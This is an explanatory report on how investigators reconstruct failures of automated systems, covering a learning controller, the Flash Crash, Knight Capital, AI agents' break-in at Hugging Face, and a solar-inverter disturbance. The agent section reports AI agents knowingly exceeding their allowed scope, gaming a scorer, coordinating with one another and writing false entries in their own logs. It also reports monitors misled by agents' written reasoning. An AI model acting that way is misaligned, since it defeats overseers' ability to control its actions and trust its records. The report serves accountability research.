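Investigators need the optimizer's state to reconstruct an update, because its running averages carry over from one update to the next. Suppose the average of past gradients is 0.5, the next gradient is 0, and the method keeps 90 per cent of the old average. The new average is 0.45, so the parameter keeps moving, whereas it would not move in a reconstruction that started the average at zero.

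Checkpoints for a controller of this size take little storage. One million parameters at 4 bytes each take up 4 MB, and two optimizer values for each parameter add 8 MB, for a total of 12 MB. Saving a checkpoint every hour takes 12 × 24 = 288 MB a day, or about 105 GB a year.

### How replay errors grow

If the controller updates its parameters once a second, a replay from an hourly checkpoint may have to repeat up to 3,600 updates. Any of them can introduce rounding differences like those that affect Waymo's simulator. A small difference in a parameter slightly changes the gradient, which then changes the parameter's next value.

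Suppose a replay starts with an error of 0.0000001 in one parameter and each update enlarges it by 1 per cent. After n updates the error is

0.0000001 × 1.01ⁿ.

The error reaches about 0.002 after 1,000 updates and 0.3 after 1,500, or 25 minutes. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the error would never exceed 0.00004, and the checkpoints would take up 1.7 GB a day. In stable training, each update may shrink the error, so engineers should measure how the error changes on their own controller before choosing an interval.

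The replay also has to be open-loop. If the rebuilt controller's choice of valve could change the tank's readings, every later update would use data that the real controller never received.

Recording a 32-byte hash of the parameters after every update would let investigators check the replay, and would add less than 3 MB of data a day. The first mismatch would show the update at which the replay departed from the original, though not the size of the difference.

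### Which experience taught the action

Once investigators have the right version of the controller, they can ask which experience led it to act as it did. Influence functions assume a fixed set of training data, but a controller that learns by trial and reward generates some of its own data. If the pump controller once opened valve B at 3.6 bar and was rewarded, it might do so more often and collect many more examples of the same choice. Removing the first example would then change which later examples existed.

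In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem by looking only at the latest batch of experience. Starting from a checkpoint, they compare gradients much as TracIn does, but they estimate each record's effect on either a chosen action or the expected total reward.

They tested the method by discarding records with harmful estimated effects before repeating an update. The systems learned from less experience and earned higher rewards in standard control, navigation and movement tasks, and in training language models on human feedback. This is good evidence that the estimates can identify records that hinder learning, but weaker evidence that they can explain one harmful action. The method also cannot trace a habit that the controller formed many batches earlier. Investigators could repeat the analysis at successive checkpoints to find when the behaviour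 appeared, then rerun the updates from just before that point without the suspect records.

### Freezing the controller or logging every change

Operators could avoid much of this reconstruction by freezing the controller between approved updates, or by saving its parameters after every change. The table is based on one update a second, 100 sensor readings a second at 4 bytes each, and 64 stored examples per update, each with a 4-byte reference.

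| Method | Storage | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly checkpoints only | 288 MB a day | A version up to an hour old |
| Hourly checkpoints, readings and example references | 345 MB a day | The version that acted, if the replay is accurate |
| All parameters after every update | 346 GB a day | The version that acted, without a replay |
| Frozen between updates | 4 MB per release | The version that acted, without a replay |

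Saving every version of the controller takes about a thousand times as much storage as saving what a replay needs, but operators would not have to keep them all. The controller could overwrite old versions unless a trigger preserved them. How long it keeps them has to depend on how long the effects of a mistake can take to appear. At the waterworks, the taps ran dry three hours and forty minutes after the controller opened the wrong valve, so the system would need to keep at least four hours of versions. At 14.4 GB an hour, that is about 58 GB.

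A log of parameter changes can also reveal faults that adaptation hides. In 65 flights, the MH-96 had ten lasting electronic failures, but pilots noticed only one, partly because the system adjusted its gain to compensate (NASA 1971). Technicians found eight of the other nine during maintenance.

Freezing the controller between updates is the simplest choice for investigators, and it lets engineers test each version before it controls anything, but the controller adapts more slowly. The other two X-15s, which used fixed gains, give a rough idea of how much this matters. Pilots rated their handling about the same as the adaptive aircraft's in most phases of flight, but the MH-96 was clearly better in thin air and during the return to the atmosphere, when conditions changed fastest. A waterworks whose pipes and demand change over weeks would therefore lose little by freezing its controller.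 An aircraft that has to adapt to damage within seconds would lose the main benefit of learning in flight, so it needs the fuller record.

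## The Flash Crash and Knight Capital: rebuilding market events

Investigators of the X-15 had to explain a single controller. In a financial market, thousands of automated traders respond to one another, so each program's inputs depend partly on what the others have just done. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market and lost over $460 million. Neither official account attributes the failure to a learned component, and the main programs in both events followed written rules.

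### Thirty-six minutes in May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. One contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where a single order book lists the offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, names the company as Waddell & Reed. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), from the joint investigation by the US futures and share regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the company used a program designed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless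 of price or how long the sale took.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The E-mini falls 5.1 per cent, and the program sells about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading for 5 seconds |
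| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the contracts at first. They then began selling them, often to each other. In 14 seconds just before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their holdings rose by only about 200.

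This resale mattered because the selling program responded to volume. In an invented example, other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9 per cent of that, or 900, in the next minute. If each of those 900 changes hands five more times within the minute, the volume rises to 10,000 + 6 × 900 = 15,400, and the program's next target is 1,386. If this pattern continues, the target levels off at about 1,960, more than twice the original 900. It would grow without limit only if each contract the program sold led to more than about 11 trades, because the program would then respond to each sale by selling more than one further contract.

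E-mini volume rose from about 74,000 contracts in the five minutes after 2:30 to about 248,000 in the five minutes before 2:45, according to figures from CME Group, which owns the exchange. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from this loop.

The CFTC and SEC staffs published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash, according to SEC (2010). Their 104-page final report took nearly five months. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) called rebuilding even a few hours of trading an "enormous undertaking", partly because the data had no standard format.

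### Did the fast traders change their behaviour?

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined every regular trade in the main E-mini contract on the day of the crash and the three days before it. Each record listed the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, and a sequence number that ordered trades within the same second. On the day of the crash, 15,422 accounts made just over a million trades.

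The researchers looked for accounts that traded a lot but never held much, and found 195. They classified the 16 that traded most often as high-frequency traders. Because they used only the three earlier days to choose these accounts, they could test whether the same accounts behaved differently during the crash. For each second t, they fitted the equation

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢ(Δpₜ₋ᵢ ÷ 0.25) + εₜ,

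where y is the group's total holding, Δy its change in one second, and Δp the change in price, which moves in steps of 0.25. The sum covers the current second and the previous 20, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The remaining letters are numbers estimated from the data.

On both the earlier days and the day of the crash, δ was −0.005, which means that the group tended to shed 0.5 per cent of its holding each second, enough to halve it in about 140 seconds. When the researchers let the numbers differ during the 13-minute fall, only one changed by a statistically significant amount. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, because they often took the last contracts available at one price just before the price moved.

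The test supports the narrower conclusion that these traders did not trigger the crash by changing how they traded. Traders who behave as usual can still be a but-for cause, just as a driver's normal speed can cause an accident on an icy road. To find out whether prices would have collapsed without the 16 accounts, the researchers would have needed to know how everyone else would have traded.

The official account drew on the study's first version, so the study is also not a fully independent check on it. Outsiders cannot easily check the study because the trading account records are confidential and the CFTC later closed academic access to them. Kirilenko and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers are unlikely ever to validate their results.

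### Objections to the official account, and the Sarao case

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted that one large order explained the crash. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the order made up less than 9 per cent of trading while the program was running, and that the program made more than half of its sales while prices were rising.

The official figures support both points. During the fall, the program sold 35,000 contracts, an average of about 2,600 a minute and roughly 7 to 8 per cent of the exchange's volume. That left 40,000 to sell during the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues found that accounts that ended the day as substantial net sellers together often sold over 5,000 contracts a minute, and 10,000 to 20,000 a minute around the lowest point. Many other traders were therefore selling too, though some may have been responding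 to the fall that the program helped to start.

Nanex, a market data company, obtained the program's individual trades and objected that the program had waited for buyers to accept its offers instead of selling to existing bidders. Waiting would have put less direct pressure on the price. But the program's offers could still have satisfied buyers who would otherwise have had to pay more, so the objection weakens the official account without refuting it.

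In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. They alleged that on many days, including 6 May 2010, he had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, makes it look as if more traders want to sell, which tends to lower the price. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year's home detention in 2020.

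His plea is good evidence of deception, but it does not establish that his spoofing was necessary for the crash. He had spoofed on other days without causing a crash, and according to the authorities he switched the program off a few minutes before the E-mini reached its low.

The trade records that Kirilenko and colleagues used could not have revealed the spoofing, because they contain only completed trades, not cancelled orders. An investigator looking for spoofing needs a record of every order that traders placed, changed or cancelled.

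### Why the venues' records were hard to join

All E-mini orders are in one order book, but American shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own book. CME Group therefore cautioned that depth, the number of orders waiting in a market, was not directly comparable between the two.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the separate sources regulators relied on in 2010, including one audit trail for shares, another for options, data feeds from individual exchanges, and brokers' responses to requests for trading data. To join two of these, investigators had to convert them to the same format and match entries using details found in both, such as an order number. They could not match entries reliably if the sources shared no such details or if the details were too coarse.

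Clocks caused further trouble. Say that the E-mini price drops at exactly 2:40 and a trader in New York sells shares in response 15 milliseconds later. If the futures exchange's clock is 20 milliseconds fast and the share exchange's is 10 milliseconds slow, the records show the share sale 15 milliseconds before the drop that prompted it. An investigator can be sure which event came first only if the recorded gap is larger than the two clocks' greatest possible errors added together. Sequence numbers settle the order within one exchange, but not between two. (Power grids have the same problem, as a later section explains.)

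An accurate timestamp does not show when a trader received the information. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC Panel Issues Report on May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) reported that New York Stock Exchange quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by at least 5 to 20 seconds for more than five minutes, starting at 2:44 p.m. A program that relied on those quotes was reacting to outdated prices. To replay its decisions, an investigator would need the quotes as the program received them, not as the exchange later recorded them.

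### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that follows orders for US shares and options across brokers and exchanges. It links the stages of each order, from arrival at a broker to cancellation or execution, and assigns customers anonymous identification numbers. The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was complete.

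The CAT removes much of the matching work for shares and options, and because it records orders as well as trades, investigators can use it to look for spoofing. But it does not cover futures, so after another crash that began in the E-mini, investigators would still have to join it to a separate record of the futures market. It also does not record what data a trading program received or how the program chose its orders.

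The CAT costs far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the agency estimated annual costs of about $55.8 million, but the budget first approved for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* puts the 2026 budget at about $156 million, after several rounds of cuts.

Critics also saw danger in keeping the personal details of everyone who traded American shares in one database. The SEC stopped collecting Social Security numbers in 2020. In 2025 it also stopped collecting names, addresses and years of birth, because hackers could use them to impersonate customers, as the SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) explains. The anonymous customer numbers remain, so investigators can still tell that the same customer traded on two exchanges, but they have to ask the broker or use another source to learn who the customer is.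 This is a small drawback compared with the added security, since reconstructing a crash depends mainly on linking accounts and only later on naming their owners.

The legal dispute was about who should pay for the CAT. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the funding arrangement, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding order (Accounting Today, *SEC Weighs Direct Funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*). The SEC approved a revised model in March 2026 (SEC, *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, 2026). In June the exchanges wrote to the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback" to the CAT, and some urged it to take over the database (Corso, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*, 2026). The securities industry's main trade group also wanted the SEC to control and fund the CAT (PLANSPONSOR, *Trade Groups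 Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*).

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to do so, using money from Congress, and opened the plan to public comment (SEC, 2026). Existing reporting duties continue in the meantime. The proposal would leave the reported information much the same. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* says it would extend some clock-synchronization requirements to the exchanges for the first time. Exchanges and brokers would have to keep their own records of what they reported for at least three years. Sarao's prosecution began nearly five years after the crash, so in a similar case those records might be gone, leaving investigators with only the central database.

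### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight's failure was much easier to explain. The firm handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS program split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

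Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had activated it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the last one, and Knight did not require a second technician to check.

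On the morning of 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

SMARS turned 212 small parent orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million on these positions and later paid a $12 million penalty, according to SEC (2013).

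Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

While SMARS was still trading, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. The incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

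The failed repair was, in effect, an accidental counterfactual test. Seven servers with the new code had been working properly, while one without it had not. The repair removed the new code from the seven, and they developed the same fault. Together with a record of which code was on each server, this is about as strong as evidence of a software fault gets. Investigators could explain why SMARS kept sending orders without knowing what other traders were doing.

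Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, but no other explanation of the orders has gained serious support. The missed server, the reused flag and the 2005 change were each necessary for the accident, and the SEC also blamed the lack of controls that would have cut SMARS off. For example, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.

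### What replaying one trader's program would show

An investigator could have confirmed the fault in Knight's system by sending one flagged order to a copy of the eighth server and reporting each child order as filled. The copy would have reproduced the failure if it kept sending child orders after the parent order was filled. This test could explain Knight's orders but not their full effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight made over half the trades, but the size of each move also depended on how other traders responded.

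Investigators of the Flash Crash had to explain how other traders responded. A copy of the mutual fund company's program, given the recorded volumes, should sell about as many contracts each minute as the original did. That would confirm that the program followed its rule and did not use the price, but it would not show whether the rule caused the crash.

Suppose the investigator then adds a limit that stops the program after the E-mini has fallen 2 per cent. Open-loop replay can show when the program would have stopped, but predicting what would have happened next requires a closed-loop simulation of the other traders, including the fast traders who resold the contracts and the buyers who withdrew. The trade records don't show what those traders would have done if prices had fallen only 2 per cent, because prices actually fell 5 per cent.

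The same gap prevents a formal analysis of actual cause. Such an analysis could in principle handle several sufficient causes, but it needs equations for how the traders responded to each other. The regulators, the exchange, Nanex and Sarao's prosecutors all described real features of the day, but their accounts still differ on how much each feature contributed to the crash.

A learned trading model would make both kinds of case harder to investigate. At Knight, engineers could find the missing code by comparing files, but a retrained model would probably differ from its predecessor in almost every parameter. After a market crash, investigators would need each firm whose trading might have mattered to provide a preserved copy of its model and the data that model had received, and no audit trail collects either.

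## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: an investigation from logs

A trading firm's order records show what its program did but not how the program decided to do it. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results, can leave more evidence, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

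OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The three reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

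### The records and the missing times

The researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's commands, results and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

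The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. To put the actions of different agents in order, the researchers looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly in time. If an agent saw 10:00 at its 100th step and 10:30 at its 160th, its 120th step would be assigned 10:10, which would be wrong if a single command had taken most of the half hour.

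To measure the error, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is a poor measure of the error in long stretches without one. The method is accurate enough to follow events over several days, but not to decide which of two actions a few seconds apart came first.

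### Late data and a model nobody could run

OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts at first and about 200 more during the first visit. It had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that favours agents whose role is already known. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day of that visit.

On the second visit, the researchers took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They found too few of the agents. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. The researchers did not receive transcripts for nearly every agent that had used the board until the third visit, in mid-August.

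The researchers then repeated the test with 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent, leaving one unexplained. If agents missing from the set had written 5 per cent of all messages, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of finding one or none of theirs in a sample of 100. The researchers' estimate that the set includes the agents that wrote over 95 per cent of messages is therefore well founded. Because many transcripts have gaps, they estimate that the transcripts record slightly over 90 per cent of board activity. Agents also communicated outside the board, which this test could not measure.

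About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the report calls HPIM. The researchers could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the researchers from running replay and counterfactual tests. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, a later investigator could still run these tests in a more secure setting.

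OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, including ones about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and collaboration. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also excluded the agents' use of message boards during training since May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

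OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed at most thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased other passages. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

Agents deliberately created false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that an automatic scorer would check the transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. All the false entries the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. The researchers found no agent that had hidden anything important this way, but they could not rule it out, because a successful deception might leave no trace in the transcript.

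The researchers learned of the false entries only on their third visit. The investigation nearly ended after the second, and if it had, they would probably have treated all the transcripts as genuine.

The machines in the earlier cases did not tamper with their own logs. A hash of the log would not have exposed these entries, because they were false when they were written. Investigators would need a second log of the commands the computer actually ran, stored where the agents could not reach it. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

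### An AI model as the reader

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to alert a human, and checked selected passages themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model that had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

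Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this method. One early chart left out a large amount of data, and one analysis described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the researchers had Sol review the case again, the new analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

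Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous". The researchers also could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change with future models.

These doubts barely affect the count of messages on the board, but they matter more for the finding that agents rarely planned to deceive people, which depends heavily on Sol's judgement. Investigators could measure Sol's errors by having people read a random sample of passages in full. They could also insert examples of known misconduct and count how many Sol finds. Reviewing the logs with a model from another developer would help too, since it may not make the same mistakes.

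### From written reasoning to motive

OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to their test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was instead to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Sol had labelled the reasons in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

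| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to tell which reason mattered more. Sol also labelled each agent with a main reason, choosing the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. But the researchers found these two reasons hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the labels carefully.

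The agents' behaviour is better evidence for the conclusion. The test's designers had unintentionally included tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Many agents had already concluded that theirs was one of these, so they had little use for a stolen solution. By 10 July, the day before the attack escalated, most messages on the board were about ways to fool the scorer.

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so the reasoning an agent has written can affect its next command. But the text does not record the calculation inside the network that produced each token. A model may write down a reason that had little influence on what it did, or omit one that had a large influence.

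One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." It then decided to continue. The first sentence is strong evidence that the agent did not simply misunderstand its instructions, because it correctly states the limit that the agent went on to break. The second is weaker evidence of why the agent continued. The impossible task and other agents' example may have led to the decision, or the model may have produced a plausible justification for something its training had already made likely.

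There are some reasons to take the agents' written reasoning seriously. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on this reasoning, so they have had less opportunity to learn to make it look innocent. These agents also wrote openly about cheating, and a search found no agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer.

Omissions from the agents' reasoning are harder to interpret. Sol found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Other records could confirm that none tried, since an attempt would be an action. The reasoning also contains no written plans to deceive people, but that is much weaker evidence that concealment played no part.

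Recent research by Anthropic suggests that written reasoning can also persuade its readers. The company studied four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an automated monitor flagged only 1 per cent of actions when it read Claude's reasoning, and far more when the reasoning was removed. This fits what OpenAI's researchers noticed about Sol. Investigators should probably judge an agent's actions before reading its reasoning.

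A record of actions without the reasons for them can also mislead. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on what it calls model forensics, points out that a harmful action does not prove a harmful motive, and that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour further have mostly found benign explanations.

An investigator with a working copy of the model could test a stated reason much as they would test a suspect sensor reading. They would restart the agent many times from the moment before it joined the attack, sometimes with the original text and sometimes with both the remark about its peers and the peers' messages deleted. If the agent joined in 45 of 50 runs with the original text and 44 of 50 without those passages, its peers probably had little influence. If it joined in only 10 of the runs without them, its peers very probably mattered. Deleting only the remark would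 be a poorer test, because the model could read the messages and write the same thing again.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had published a plan for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Under the plan, as The Decoder describes it, AI companies would log every incident in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review a deeper investigation of the worst incidents. In a May report, METR had documented 44 such incidents at major developers.

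The investigators would first establish what the agents did, under what conditions, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for what in training led to the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. The table compares the access METR proposed with the access the researchers had at OpenAI.

| Proposed access | At OpenAI |
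|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | Only Sol, not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | Slightly over 90 per cent of board activity, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Origin in training out of scope |
| Retraining without suspect data, for the deepest investigations | Origin in training out of scope |

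The last two rows mattered in this case. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, which might explain why hundreds joined a project that others had started. The outside researchers could not test this explanation because they lacked access to training. With that access, they could have counted how often OpenAI rewarded an agent for accepting another agent's request, then retrained from an earlier checkpoint without those examples, as in the tests proposed for Waymo's school-bus fault.

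METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation. Retraining even part of a large model would be expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for the most serious incidents.

### Objections to OpenAI's terms

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation and let the researchers study the logs only in its offices. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

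Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that trade secrecy is no excuse, because outside experts can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about intellectual property.

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers and supported the publication of their report. It called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and promised to use what it had learned to better support future investigations. The researchers praised the company for answering questions openly and sharing more data when they asked. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they gathered much of the report's best evidence on the second return visit.

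However, goodwill is a weak basis for an investigation. The researchers disclose that they knew a report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators do not depend on a manufacturer's invitation. As with Cruise and Tesla, the company under investigation controlled the data, and here it also decided which questions outsiders could ask.

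### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had engaged METR to investigate four of Anthropic's own incidents. The terms were broader than OpenAI's, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

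Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test sessions but missed a set containing the fourth incident, which took place in January and which Anthropic did not find until August. This gave the company reason to search more widely, and The Next Web reported the scale of its eventual search in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

On 23 November 2026, METR's list of updates included no report from this inquiry. The list also omits the Hugging Face report, so METR may have published findings elsewhere. Earlier that month, METR released a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that study as separate from the incident inquiry. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said it had received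 "unprecedented access to internal data" for the study, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could report its estimates.

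## Power-grid disturbances and what a learned controller should record

Controllers on a power grid influence one another mainly through the grid itself, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which used written messages that investigators could read afterwards. When one controller disconnects a generator, the voltage and frequency change and other controllers respond. Investigators did not attribute the 2016 loss of solar power in California or the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to a learned component. But both involved automatic equipment whose logic the grid's operators did not fully know, so they raise some of the same problems as a neural network would.

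### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire reached high-voltage lines in Southern California and caused 15 short circuits, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. After the short circuit at 11:45 a.m., protective equipment isolated the damaged line within about 42 milliseconds. Solar plants over a wide area still reduced their output by a total of 1,178 megawatts (MW). They did so in response to the disturbance, not because the fault had disconnected them from the grid.

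Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into alternating current in step with the grid. It does this with a phase-locked loop, a control function that tracks the grid's voltage wave and estimates its frequency. Inverters supplying about 700 MW had estimated a frequency below 57 hertz (Hz), although the actual frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, and their settings made them shut down within 10 milliseconds.

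The estimate was wrong because a short circuit can suddenly shift the voltage wave. A simplified calculation shows how small a shift is enough. In 10 milliseconds a 60 Hz wave completes 0.6 of a cycle, or 216 degrees. If the fault sets the wave back by 11 degrees in that time, the inverter measures only 205 degrees and calculates

205 ÷ 360 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 56.9 Hz.

The wave then continues at 60 Hz, so an inverter that waited a moment would measure a normal frequency. The manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed on a delay of five seconds, about 120 times the length of the fault, before a low frequency shuts an inverter down.

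Another 450 MW or so paused because the voltage had dropped below 90 per cent of normal, and that output returned over about two minutes. Roughly 100 MW more shut down because of excess current on the inverters' direct-current side, which the manufacturers could not yet explain.

### How investigators found the wrong estimate

The local utility's monitoring system read the plants' output about once every four seconds. Its readings showed investigators how much power was lost but not why, and a 42-millisecond fault had only about a one-in-a-hundred chance of coinciding with a reading. Fault recorders at substations had saved the voltage waveform. The inverter manufacturers played these recordings into their inverters, and one inverter model's frequency estimate dropped very close to the 57 Hz setting.

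This was an open-loop replay on real hardware, and it is good evidence because it reproduced the kind of error that the explanation requires. However, the recorders were at substations, and the wave may have looked different at the inverters' terminals. That might be why the estimate came close to the setting instead of falling clearly below it. Investigators would not have had to infer the inverters' frequency estimates if the inverters had stored them.

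The manufacturers also knew where the setting came from. A NERC standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or lower. NERC meant that plants were allowed to disconnect at those frequencies, but manufacturers had read it as a requirement. Investigators could not have learned this from any recording of the fault. If training had produced the setting, the manufacturer's engineers could not have told them its origin either, and they would have had to look for it in the training data.

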